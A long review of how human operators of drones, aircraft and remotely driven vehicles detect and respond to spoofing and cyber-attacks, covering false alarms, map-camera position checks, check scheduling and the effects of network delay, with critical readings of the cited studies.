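The article and the thesis appear to disagree about how suspicion relates to response time. According to the article, officers took longer to respond to attacks that the aid had missed, and these attacks also made them more suspicious. The thesis reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would mean that more suspicious officers responded faster. The findings could both be true if missed attacks slowed everyone down, but the more suspicious officers within each scenario responded faster. Or the thesis may have scored time so that a higher number meant a faster response. Until it is clear which explanation is right, the experiment is poor evidence that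 suspicion itself slows people down.

The results seem to favour a sensitive aid, because a missed attack does much more harm than a false warning. But each officer dealt with only a couple of false warnings, and in service there would be many more because attacks are rare. Suppose an aid monitors 10,000 flights, ten of them under attack. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false warning on one ordinary flight in a hundred, operators will see nine true warnings and about a hundred false ones.

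### What pilots do when the false alarms continue

Airline pilots in a simulator responded quite differently after repeated false alarms. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) exposed each of 30 pilots with Airbus A320 experience to attacks on three cockpit systems. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber-attacks, but not what form the attacks would take or when they would come.

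One target was the collision-avoidance system, which first announces nearby traffic and then instructs the pilot to climb or descend if the other aircraft comes closer. Pilots have to obey within seconds. The researchers tried to trigger ten false alerts in a single flight. Of the 30 pilots, 26 turned off the instructions, after four or five alerts on average, and 11 of the 26 ended up with the whole system on standby. Of the four who left it fully on, three thought the alerts were false but that losing the real ones would be more dangerous. The fourth did not know that the instructions alone could be turned off.

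The researchers also set off a false "pull up" warning about 500 feet above the ground during the landing approach. Twenty pilots abandoned the landing, and they generally described the decision as automatic. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 switched the warning system off and eight landed despite the warning. Another pilot had already switched the system off on the first approach. None of these 12 pilots would have trusted it again later in the flight.

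Across both attacks, pilots switched the system off entirely in 23 of 60 cases. Each decision was reasonable by itself, since the pilot was fairly sure that the alarm was false and it was interfering with flying. But the attacker benefits twice, first from the disruption the false alarms cause and then because the crew has turned off a protection it may need against a real mountain or aircraft. Gay and colleagues measured the response to a first or second false warning, before this process has properly begun.

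The third attack triggered no alarm. Landing aircraft can follow a radio beam, the glideslope, down to the runway, and the researchers supplied a false one that led to the far end of the runway. On the first approach, 26 of the 30 pilots broke off, at an average height of 930 feet and little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four had a good view of the runway and landed by eye. Some of the 26 never identified the problem, and as a group they chose five different ways of making the next approach. They could still respond safely without a diagnosis, because climbing away and trying again was a well-practised action that was right whether the cause was a fault, an attack or their own mistake.

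### Student pilots with nothing to warn them

When no such action is available, the diagnosis matters more, and people's first diagnosis is usually wrong. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna with no alarms and no air traffic control. In the first of three scenarios, false distances and headings led the aircraft towards the wrong airport. In the second, false speeds and headings during a bad-weather approach to Tampa led the student towards a parallel runway. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

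The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, during which a light aircraft at 110 knots would cover more than two and a half kilometres. All of them seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to call someone on the radio when unsure. Students at every level knew little about spoofing, and those who reacted quickly often gave the wrong explanation.

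That misdiagnosis was partly reasonable, because two of the scenarios changed the indicated airspeed, which aircraft measure from air pressure, not GPS. Spoofing would not normally affect it, so a pilot who sees it fall to zero is right to suspect a failed instrument first. The diversion to the wrong airport is a better test of whether pilots notice spoofing. Even then, the simulator could not falsify the map display, which kept showing the students the aircraft's true position and track. A real attack would probably remove that clue.

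Durieux and colleagues also report that the students showed confirmation bias, overconfidence and other errors of reasoning. One analyst coded these from the students' behaviour, and the researchers say the codes are not validated measures. The students' actions, such as starting the procedure for an engine failure, are more informative than the labels.

The claim that experience sped up responses has a worse problem, because the test behind it appears to compare the wrong numbers. Average times do fall, from 52.3 seconds for beginners to 46.9 for the middle group and 42.0 for the most advanced. To test the difference, the researchers report an F value, which compares the gaps between groups with the spread inside them, of 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71. The usual critical value for three groups totalling 30 people is about 3.35, whereas 7.71 is the value for two groups totalling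 six numbers. Comparing the three average times with the labels 1, 2 and 3 that stand for the experience levels gives exactly 221.90. That test shows only that the times are larger numbers than the labels. Experience may well help, but testing whether it did here requires knowing how much individual times varied within each group, which the averages don't show.

### Drivers whose cars miss the hazard

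Driving researchers call it a silent failure when automation goes wrong without warning. The cause is usually a software limitation rather than an attacker, but a driver whose car has failed to detect a pedestrian faces much the same task either way.

In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers each faced six silent failures in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Some drivers had an ordinary view of the road. Others saw coloured boxes round the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both. When the car missed a pedestrian, the only sign of a problem was an absent box or a line running straight through the person.

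Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed (85.3%), with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. These figures probably overstate how well drivers handle silent failures. Six events for each of 48 drivers would make 288, so the analysis leaves out about a quarter of them. The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then had six in one drive, which must have kept them more alert than they would be on an ordinary commute. At night they took over less often and about 0.6 seconds later.

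The boxes raised drivers' self-rated awareness of the situation the most. Awareness was lower with the boxes and path together than with the boxes alone, perhaps because the view became cluttered. The displays made drivers more likely to take over by raising this awareness, and the researchers detected no separate effect. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had turned out, so part of this link may exist because reacting in time made them feel more aware. The paper's discussion says awareness was higher at night, but its statistics, which are the better guide, show it was lower.

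Showing the planned path made drivers trust the car more even as it failed in front of them, which should worry designers of control stations. A smooth line on a screen looks reliable whatever it is based on. The boxes showing what the software had detected were more useful because drivers could compare them with what they saw for themselves.

### From the cockpit to the control station

Apart from the pilots at Creech and the officers in the ground-vehicle experiment, the people in these studies sat in a vehicle or a simulator and could look through a windscreen. The airline pilots could check the false glideslope against the runway and its lights, and the drivers could see the pedestrian. A remote operator instead has a camera picture, which arrives over the same link as everything else and may itself be false. If the picture is genuine, comparing it with the map partly makes up for the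 lack of a direct view.

The response times therefore do not apply to remote operators. Remote operators lack the sound and motion that might alert them sooner, and the link adds a delay. But many of them can stop the vehicle and think, which a pilot in flight cannot do, and a colleague in the same room can check whether other vehicles have the same problem.

How people reason about odd readings probably does carry over. Suspecting a fault first, rather than an attack, is sensible anywhere because faults are more common. The remote officers took a missing warning as reassurance, and there is no reason to think a person in a cockpit would behave differently. Repeated false alarms should lead a remote operator to take alarms less seriously at least as quickly as an airline pilot would, since the operator is in no personal danger if an alarm is real.

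A robotaxi fleet's human assistants see a car only after its software sends a help request, so their suspicion can do little to reveal an attack. The fleet depends almost entirely on its detection aids.

### What a good warning should tell the operator

No tested standard exists for the wording or layout of attack warnings. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, from the University of Michigan's ARC, describes a project begun with the US Army in 2025 to present threat alerts, vehicle status and available countermeasures without overloading the operator. In the meantime, the studies above give some guidance.

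A bare "cyber-attack detected" warning leaves the operator with most of the questions the pilots at Creech asked. A better warning gives the mismatch that triggered it, such as "Route changed at 14:02. No command from your station. Drone now heading north-east." An operator who had just used a backup station would see at once what had happened. Another operator could compare the heading with the camera picture. Where possible, the warning should show the vehicle's raw data alongside the software's interpretation, for the same reason the boxes helped the drivers.

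The aid should then offer an action that is safe whether the cause is an attack or a fault, because the operator often won't be able to tell which it is. Climbing away from the runway worked well for the airline pilots for this reason. A survey drone might instead hold at a safe height on inertial navigation for a minute. The display should show how long the operator has to decide and what the vehicle will do if the operator doesn't respond. It should also list which functions the aid has checked since the alert, so that a pilot who fears a second stage of the attack can judge whether to continue.

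The aid must also show its own status. If one of its three computers gives a different result from the other two, the operator should know. When the aid cannot run a check, perhaps because the ground log is unavailable, the screen should show that the check is off. Otherwise an operator will take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no attack, as some of the officers seem to have done when the aid missed one. A short, permanent list of what the aid does and does not monitor would help for the same reason.

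Operators need a way to deal with nuisance alarms without turning the warning system off. An operator who has checked a warning and found it false should be able to silence that warning for a few minutes while the other checks keep running. The display should group repeated warnings from the same source into a single entry with a count rather than hide them, because a run of false alarms may itself be the attack.

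A later SERC project set out to develop a Sentinel that takes operators' attitudes to risk into account. Pilots differ in these attitudes, as with the one at Creech who would have ended the mission anyway, and an aid could offer a cautious pilot more reassurance. But it would be safer to give everyone the same warning and make the adjustment in training. If the same evidence produced a mild warning for one pilot and an urgent one for another, neither could hand the problem to a colleague without explaining how the aid had adjusted its warnings for them.

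Finally, the warning should reach people other than the operator. An on-call expert can help only if they can see the same evidence on screen as the operator, and crews preparing other aircraft need to know before take-off that an aircraft in the fleet may carry malicious code.

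## Checking the vehicle's reported position by eye

When a detection aid warns that a drone may be off course, the operator can often confirm or rule this out with a position check, which means comparing the camera picture with the map at the drone's reported location. If the map shows a motorway junction there and the camera shows a golf course, the reported position is probably wrong.

The check is particularly useful against stealthy attacks, because the picture reveals the whole accumulated error, however small each false step was.

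### Making the check

If a warning names one of six survey drones, the operator selects that drone, opens its camera feed and finds its marker on the map. Before studying the picture, it helps to work out from the map what the camera should show, such as a road running north-east with a side street joining it from the left. An operator who starts with the picture may settle for a spot on the map near the marker that only roughly fits.

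The operator then looks for the predicted feature. Its shape and angle matter more than its type, since a town has hundreds of crossroads but perhaps only one place where five roads meet. The drone's height determines how much ground the picture covers. A camera with a 60-degree field of view, pointing straight down from 100 metres, takes in a strip about 115 metres wide. If the drone is 20 metres out of place, most of the expected scene is still visible, and the operator can find the error only by looking carefully at where the road crosses the picture. If the drone is 300 metres out of place, none of the expected scene is in view.

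The operator can also check the drone's reported course against movement in the camera picture. If the map shows the drone flying parallel to a railway, the railway should keep its place and angle in the picture. If it slides to one side, the drone is on a different course from the one reported.

Over forest or open water, the operator may have nothing to compare with the map. The operator can then wait, or send the drone towards a distinctive landmark. If the reported position is false, the landmark will not appear when the map shows the drone above it. Both options take time, and a drone steering by a false signal may meanwhile travel further in the wrong direction.

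The procedure relies on the camera feed being genuine. Operators can reasonably assume this when someone is spoofing satellite signals by radio, because the camera does not depend on the satellite receiver. But an intruder who has got into the vehicle's software or the link could replace the live video with a recording of an earlier flight along the planned route. An operator who suspects a recording can turn the camera and see whether the picture follows, though an intruder able to generate convincing pictures on demand would pass this test.

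The check also depends on an accurate map. A new housing estate missing from the map, a jammed camera mount or a broken receiver can each cause a mismatch between the map and the camera view without any attack. The operator should stop relying on the reported position when there is a mismatch, but the mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it.

### Thirty-six people and a simulated fleet

Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, tested whether people can check a drone's reported position by eye while busy with other work. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, used RESCHU-SA, a simulator from Duke University, to supervise three drones in one session of 18 minutes and six in another. During a simulated attack, the map shows the drone's false position while the video shows the view from its true one.

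Participants also had to direct the drones to targets, keep them out of hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random, and count the road intersections in the picture at each target. Over the two sessions, each participant received 15 warnings of a possible attack, eight real and seven false. In a real attack, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course, and the warning came 10 to 20 seconds later. A participant who thought the drone was under attack could override it and send it home.

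Participants identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings. Each session had six or nine warnings, and in 65% of sessions participants misjudged at most one. Someone who called every warning real would have been right 53% of the time, so the camera helped. The participants had a tutorial and a practice session, but no special training in comparing pictures with maps.

The paper also reports that "12 (17%) participants" lost one or more drones, and the abstract repeats the percentage, but 12 of the 36 participants would be 33%. The 17% fits 12 of the 72 sessions, so participants lost at least one drone in about one session in six. If each of those sessions involved a different participant, a third of the participants lost a drone, about twice the share the abstract suggests.

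Participants who took longer to decide were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.375. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that early detection is better, but confusing parts of the map could also explain it, by both slowing people down and misleading them. In that case, telling operators to hurry would not make them more accurate. More time spent counting intersections was also associated with poorer detection. This is easier to interpret, because a person studying one drone's picture isn't checking another's.

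Supervising six drones instead of three did not significantly change how well people detected attacks. The total damage score from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4, an increase of roughly 60% per drone. Participants apparently kept up the position checks at the expense of route planning, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest fall in detection.

Video game experience helped. The two participants who played every day judged every warning correctly and lost no drones, while people with no gaming experience accounted for seven of the 12 cases of lost drones. Two people are too few to justify recruiting gamers, but the wider pattern was statistically significant and suggests that practice with similar displays is worthwhile.

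The attacks in this experiment were not stealthy. A drone flying at 15 metres a second that turns 45 degrees off its reported course is about 230 metres from its reported position after 20 seconds. With a drift of one metre a second, the error would be 20 metres. The participants also always had a warning naming the drone, so the 78% is how often they confirmed an obvious deviation, not how often people would notice one unprompted. The remedy was also easier than in real life. A real drone whose receiver still accepts the false signal needs another way to navigate before it can fly home.

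### What a verdict is worth when attacks are rare

In the experiment, eight of every 15 warnings were real. At that rate, an operator's verdict of "attacked" is right about 85% of the time. In service, most warnings will probably be false, so the same verdict would be right less often.

Suppose 5% of warnings are real and operators judge them as accurately as the participants did. Out of 1,000 warnings, 50 are real, and operators correctly identify 39 of them. They also mistake 152 (16%) of the 950 false warnings for attacks. They therefore report 191 attacks, of which 39, or about 20%, are real.

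| Share of checks made during a real attack | "Attacked" is right | "Not attacked" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 15, as in the experiment | 85% | 77% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

The operator's eyesight is the same in every row. When attacks are rare, the check is much better at ruling out an attack than at confirming one, and the operator should respond accordingly. A 20% chance of an attack can still justify sending the drone home if losing it would be more than four times as bad as recalling it needlessly, but it would not justify announcing an attack to everyone else in the airspace.

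A second opinion makes an "attacked" verdict more reliable. If a colleague with the same error rates independently checked the 191 drones, they would confirm about 30 of the 39 real attacks and 24 of the 152 false alarms. A verdict of "attacked" from both people would then be right about 56% of the time, but the second check would have dismissed nine real attacks. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same ambiguous street are likely to make the same mistake. The second person should therefore look a minute later, when the drone is over different ground.

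The error rates would probably shift as well, because an operator who has found 19 in 20 warnings to be false will expect the next one to be false and want clearer evidence before reporting an attack. That would reduce needless recalls and increase missed attacks, but nobody has measured by how much for this task.

### Roads, coastlines and buildings

Zhu and colleagues found that participants preferred to compare roads. Distinctive road patterns made up 59.3% of the landmarks they used, and the rest were buildings with an unusual shape or colour and boundaries between land and sea. Decisions based on road patterns were also correct most often, at 86.1%, compared with 80.7% for buildings and 79.6% for boundaries between land and sea.

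Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019), describe the same experiment and count 641 attempts at a check, more than one for each warning. They give an error rate of 15.0% for road patterns, whereas the earlier paper's figure implies 13.9%. The two papers agree on the other landmarks, and roads have the lowest error rate either way, so the discrepancy hardly matters. It is less clear that roads are really better, because the gap is only five or six percentage points, the attempts came from 36 people, and the participants chose which landmarks to use. They may have turned to coastlines and buildings mainly where the roads were no help.

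It is also unclear whether operators should all learn one method. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the participants' behaviour with hidden Markov models, which infer the unseen stages of a person's work from the sequence of their actions. Two strategies dominated, and the researchers found no significant difference between strategies in how often people detected attacks correctly. The 2018 paper predicted that teaching better search strategies would improve results. That may still be true of a strategy few participants thought of, but the common ones seem to work about equally well.

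### Deciding when to check

The participants checked the drone's position when a warning prompted them to. A stealthy attack may produce no warning, so someone has to decide in advance when the operator should check. Frequent checks take the operator's attention away from other vehicles, while infrequent ones give an attacker time to steer the drone off course. Elfar and colleagues calculate the schedule and the drone's route together, so that the drone is over recognisable ground when a check is due.

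They model the flight as a stochastic game, in which players take turns choosing moves and chance decides some of the outcomes. One player is the drone, together with the software that tells the operator when to check, and the other is the attacker. Chance decides whether each check gives the right answer.

In the game, the drone has a reported position and a true position, and only the attacker knows the true one. The map is a grid, and the drone moves one square at a time in any of eight directions. The drone's chosen move changes its reported position. The attacker then chooses the actual movement, but can shift it by at most one compass step from the chosen direction, because a larger change would trigger the automatic detectors. If the drone tries to fly north, it goes north-west, north or north-east. It could be in any of three squares after one such move, five after two and seven after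 three.

The probability that a check succeeds depends on both the drone's true position and its reported one. If the true square looks much like the reported one, the operator will probably miss the attack. This complicates planning because PRISM-games, the program used to solve the game, assumes that every player can see everything. Given both positions, it would produce instructions such as "if the attacker has pushed the drone east, check now". Nobody could follow them, because the check is meant to find out whether an attacker has pushed the drone at all.

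### Moving the attacker's turns to the end

The solution is a delayed-action game, which Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019) define in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*. In the original game, the drone and the attacker alternate moves until the operator makes a check. The delayed version has the same moves in a different order. The drone first makes all its moves up to the check, and the program stores them in a queue. The attacker then replies to them one at a time, with the same limits as before, and the result of the check is then determined by chance.

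Suppose the drone makes two moves, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the attacker replies with *b*₁ and *b*₂, and *θ* is the request to check. Delaying the attacker's replies until after the request changes the order from *a*₁*b*₁*a*₂*b*₂*θ* to *a*₁*a*₂*θb*₁*b*₂. Both orders lead to the same pair of positions, because the reported position depends only on the drone's moves, and the true position depends only on the attacker's replies and where the drone started. But in the delayed order, the drone chooses both moves before the attacker replies, so its plan cannot depend on replies it could not see. The paper proves that the two games reach corresponding situations with the same probability.

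If the check succeeds, the operator learns the true position and the game restarts from there. If it fails, the program discards the attacker's replies, and the drone can fly on or request another check. Dividing the mission at each successful check also makes the calculation more manageable, because a computer can solve the stretches in parallel.

This reordering makes the plan pessimistic, because the attacker acts only after the drone has committed to every move before the check, as if the attacker had read the flight plan. Real attackers seldom know this much. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that their plans are conservative, and that for some systems the method may find no workable plan even though a less cautious one would usually succeed.

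### A flight across a ten-by-ten grid

To test the method, Elfar and colleagues divided a map into a 10-by-10 grid, with a target square to reach and hazard squares to avoid. They did not let the attacker interfere at the very beginning, because otherwise no plan could guarantee that the drone would reach the target.

The longer the drone flew before the first check, the less reliable that check became. Each extra move adds squares where the drone might be, and a worst-case attacker will steer it to whichever one looks most like the reported square. Waiting also has an advantage, because the drone mostly gets closer to the target as it flies.

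A check at step 6 was a good compromise. It added less distance to the journey than checks slightly earlier or later, and it was almost as reliable as a check at step 7 or 8. By around step 9, no route could guarantee that the drone would avoid every hazard for that long without a correction.

Waiting before checking is sometimes better than checking as early as possible. In the companion study, on an 8-by-8 grid, the most reliable check came at step 4 when the attacker could interfere only after step 2. Waiting until step 4 probably helped because the true and reported positions would have had little time to separate by step 3. When the attacker could start one step earlier, the best time to check was step 3.

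One check was never enough for the whole flight. A successful check restores the correct position, but the attacker can start pushing the drone off course again on the next move. On the 10 by 10 grid, the drone needed more than four checks before the plan could guarantee even a probability above zero of reaching the target against the worst attacker. The smaller grid needed at least three checks. Elfar and colleagues report that the drone's chance of reaching the target there ranged from 33.7% against the most damaging attacker to 94.4% against the least damaging one.

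The calculation grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. The program had to consider 948 game states for a first check at step 3, 119,078 at step 6, and 2,165,888 at step 8. Building the model took under three seconds at step 3 and about an hour and a half at step 8. In principle, each extra step could multiply the states by 24, because the drone has eight moves and the attacker has up to three replies to each, but the edges of the map and the hazards kept the actual growth to between four and six times per step.

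The number of states still grows too fast for a detailed map. Halving the width of the squares doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same ground. If the number of states keeps quadrupling with each step, planning 16 steps ahead instead of eight would require more than a hundred billion states. Elfar and colleagues suggest approximate methods, which would cover larger maps with some loss of accuracy.

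### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee holds for the model, whose weakest part is the estimate of how often a check succeeds. The researchers had people rate how similar 100 pairs of locations looked, on a scale from one to five, and trained a program to predict the ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks. The planner treats high similarity as a high chance of confusion. This is sensible for ranking locations, but a similarity rating is not an error rate, and the researchers did not measure how often checks succeed for every pair of squares, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

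The model also leaves out the operator's skill, fatigue and workload, and gives a second attempt the same chance of success as the first. A tired operator who has just mistaken one housing estate for another will probably do so again a minute later. A plan that relies on repeated checks therefore probably overestimates how often operators will succeed, even though it also overestimates the threat from attackers.

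Nobody in the study flew a mission with the schedule. In the only test with people, participants saw a picture of the target and pictures of two places where an attack could take the drone, one from the shortest route and the other from the safer planned route. They chose which place was less likely to pass for the target. One group more often chose the picture for the safer route. The other group showed no real preference, and some of its members said they had too little time to look at both pictures. A carefully chosen landmark doesn't help an operator who has no time to study it, which is another reason not to read the earlier correlation between slow decisions and mistakes as an argument for haste.

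The rarity of attacks also affects routine checks the most. If one scheduled check in 1,000 takes place during an attack, about 199 in every 200 reports of an attack would be false at the error rates from the 2018 experiment. People might make fewer false reports when no warning has led them to expect trouble, but the rate would have to fall enormously before a single report was reliable enough to act on. A mismatch in a routine check should therefore prompt a second check over better landmarks, not an immediate recall.

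### Whether software can now do it better

In 2020, *DeepSIM* described software that makes a similar comparison, checking a drone's camera picture against stored satellite images of its reported position. It detected spoofing with a success rate of about 95%, in less than a tenth of a second. The newer systems also calculate where the drone is.

*AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) locates a drone by comparing its camera view with satellite images, using a public map of ground height and building outlines from OpenStreetMap. The program scales and rotates the satellite image to fit the camera's view, then finds matching points in the two. It discards matches on buildings, because the height map covers only bare ground and would place a rooftop at street level. It calculates the drone's position from the remaining points and tracks its movement between fixes. Over 55 kilometres of real flight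 around Austin, Texas, the average error was 5.88 metres. However, an operator supplied the rough starting position, and the researchers processed the flights afterwards and did not test the delay a live system would have. They also warn that a large structure missing from the map can lead the program to a consistent but wrong position.

Relying on a rough starting position is a problem if a spoofer has already moved the drone several kilometres. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a program that searches a much larger area by looking at the arrangement of buildings. It joins neighbouring buildings into triangles and compares the triangles' angles and sizes, and the buildings' shapes, with a public database of building outlines. Unlike the colours and textures in a photograph, these don't change with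 the season or the light. The program located all seven test flights when searching 254 square kilometres, with final errors between 4 and 38 metres, and five of the seven when searching 452 square kilometres. Methods that compared appearance located none of them in either area. The program needs buildings, and the drone has to fly some distance to see enough of them. The test flights ranged from 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres.

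Working from a single slanted picture is harder. In *SatFix*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a skilled operator can work out a drone's position from the map and the camera. Their program had a median error of 45.66 metres with one picture and 21.96 metres with nine. With one picture, it placed the drone within 50 metres of its true position only 52% of the time, so an alarm set to go off at a 50-metre disagreement would sound for nearly half of all pictures from drones that had reported their position correctly. The program also has to be given the map square, about 630 metres across, that contains the drone. The test pictures came from Google Earth, so they lacked the haze and darkness of real flights.

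For cars, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, check the manoeuvre instead of the position. Their system uses an AI model that handles images and text to determine whether the car is turning, stopping or going straight, based on the front camera and motion sensors. It then compares the result with the movement implied by the satellite data. On recorded drives with simulated spoofing, it caught every false turn and every case in which the satellite data showed a stationary car moving. It was right in 88% to 93% of cases where the reported position froze while the car drove on. It does not cover slow drift, since a car that drifts 300 metres off its reported position may still make the same turns as the satellite data shows.

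None of these studies compares software and people on the same pictures, and Durieux and colleagues note that spoofing research often neglects the human side. Still, software now looks like the better first check for a drone flying over well-mapped, built-up land in daylight. It can measure the error in metres, whereas participants in the 2018 experiment only had to say whether a drone was under attack. It can monitor every vehicle in a fleet constantly, and if it runs on board, it keeps working when someone jams the link. It also gives the drone a position to steer by, so the drone may be able to fly home after the operator stops trusting the satellite receiver.

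Continuous checking brings back the problem of false alarms. A program that checks once a second and wrongly finds a mismatch 1% of the time will raise 36 false alarms an hour for each vehicle. Designers can reduce these by having the program wait for several mismatches in a row before it raises an alarm. The wait does little harm when the reported position drifts slowly, because the error grows by only a few metres in a few seconds.

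Software also has some of the same weaknesses as the operator. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists the need for visible features as a drawback of camera-based checks, and without such features neither a program nor a person can locate a drone over open sea. Aldeen and colleagues note that changes in light, weather and season make it much harder to match a camera picture to a map. Falsified video defeats both kinds of check, although tampering with the picture on its way to the operator does not affect software on board.

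A person is still useful where the map is out of date or the scene is unusual, because people can recognise a half-built stadium or a flooded field and allow for it. It makes sense for the software to check continuously and alert the operator when its estimate disagrees with the satellite position or it cannot find a match. The operator would then see mainly the pictures the software had failed on, and would probably do worse on them than the participants did in 2018. The control station can help by showing the reported position and the software's estimate on the same map, with the live picture alongside, so that the operator has two specific places to compare.

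## Guiding the vehicle over a disrupted link

Even when operators know where the vehicle is, they still have to guide it, often over a link that is slow or patchy but has not failed. The cause may be a jammer, a crowded mobile network or poor coverage. In all three cases, the operator can slow the vehicle and rely less on the link without first identifying the cause.

### The parts of the delay

The total delay has three parts. The first is camera-to-screen delay, the time from an event in front of the vehicle's camera to its appearance on the operator's display. The second is the operator's response time. The third is command-to-movement delay, the time from when the operator moves a control to when the vehicle physically responds.

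Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the two machine parts of the delay in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. They put an LED in front of a research car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, and timed how long the sensor took to respond after the LED lit up. They also attached one gyroscope to the operator's steering wheel and another to the car's, and timed the gap between the two wheels starting to turn. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg, the delay was about 200 milliseconds from camera to screen and about 300 from command to movement, or about 500 in total.

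The network caused little of this delay, adding about 15 milliseconds to the video and 10 to the commands. Provost and colleagues attribute about 120 milliseconds to the camera and 270 to the car's steering system, though they obtained both figures by subtraction. The car stood still throughout, so the tests did not include the signal changes that a moving car encounters. Still, a better camera and faster steering would probably reduce the delay more than a faster network would, leaving more room for any delay that a jammer adds.

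Published delays are often not comparable. An earlier version of the Luxembourg equipment measured about 800 milliseconds from command to movement alone, probably because it registered a turn only when the wheel passed a fixed sensor. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 162 to 178 milliseconds for a system in Modena, but this includes only the time the video takes to reach the screen.

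Researchers measure the operator's reaction time by making a hazard appear at a known moment and timing the operator's first movement of the brake or wheel. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 0.2 to 3 seconds.

### What the delay costs in metres

At 50 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in 120 milliseconds, 6.9 metres in half a second and 28 metres in two seconds. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car at that speed, with the half-second delay found in Luxembourg and an operator who takes one second to respond, the car travels 21 metres before it begins to brake. The half-second delay accounts for about seven of those metres.

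Delay affects steering more than braking because the operator steers continuously. At 50 km/h, a car that points two degrees away from its lane drifts sideways by about half a metre a second. The operator sees the drift late, turns the wheel, sees no effect and turns it further. By the time the video shows the car responding, the operator has steered too far and has to correct the other way. If the delay is long enough, each correction is larger than the last and the car swings from side to side until it leaves the road.

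In remote assistance, steering doesn't depend on the network. The car uses its own sensors to follow a suggested path, which stays in the same place on the road however late it arrives. Remote driving starts to fail when the delay reaches a few tenths of a second, while assistance to a waiting vehicle still works with a delay of several seconds unless the scene changes in the meantime.

A remote driver's simplest defence is to slow down. To travel no more than two metres during the equipment's delay, a car must stay below about 14 km/h with a half-second delay, or about 7 km/h with a one-second delay.

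### How remote control breaks down

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured how delay degrades remote driving in 180 simulated drives. A program took the place of the human driver. It found the lane markings in video from the car and sent back steering commands, aiming for 30 km/h. The researchers added fixed delays and ran each of six conditions 30 times, on routes with straights, right-angle turns and long bends.

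| Delay added to video | Delay added to commands | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 75 ms | None | 93% |
| 150 ms | None | 50% |
| 225 ms | None | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added delay, but in their results the steepest fall comes between 75 and 150 milliseconds. The equipment already took about 62 milliseconds to deliver the video, so adding 75 and 150 milliseconds produced measured delays of about 136 and 211 milliseconds. The direction of the delay made little difference. The program completed 11 of 30 drives with 225 extra milliseconds on the video alone, and nine with the same total split between video and commands.

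A person would not fail at the same delays. The program responded faster than anyone could, but a person who notices the car weaving can slow down or steer more gently. Even without added delay, the program also strayed about 2.3 metres or more from its reference line 5% of the time. The thresholds are therefore specific to this program, but the pattern is a useful warning, because an extra 75 milliseconds of delay turned a nearly reliable system into one that failed half the time.

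The performance of people driving a simulated robot with a joystick declined more gradually. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten people with delays from zero to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed did not fall significantly further between 400 and 500. That is a poor basis for a safety limit, because ten people are too few to rule out a further decline, and performance that has stopped getting worse may already be unacceptable.

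According to Kamtam and colleagues, steady delays below 170 milliseconds have little effect, operators can adapt to delays of up to about 300 milliseconds, and control becomes nearly impossible above 700. At a second or more, people tend to move and wait, sending a short command and watching the result before sending the next.

These limits depend on speed and on the task. A slow robot that can pause between movements tolerates longer delays than a fast car. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, cite a simulated drive at 55 miles an hour in which a delay of 170 milliseconds significantly impaired driving. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), by contrast, people guiding a medical robot reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts at a one-way delay of 15 milliseconds and in the same number at 300.

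### Steady and variable delay

Operators can learn to allow for a steady delay, but not for one that keeps changing. In *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, Liu, Kwak and colleagues recorded delays on a 4G network during a 22-mile drive round a university campus. They then simulated these delays in a laboratory, where 11 people steered a one-tenth-scale car round a track. When the delay varied at random around an average of 95 milliseconds, lap times doubled and lane errors tripled compared with no delay. With a constant delay of 358 milliseconds, the longest recorded on the drive, lap times were only 1.5 times as long and lane errors doubled.

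The drivers adapted to the constant delay over five laps. With the random delay, they could not tell whether a command had taken effect, and some began to stop and start.

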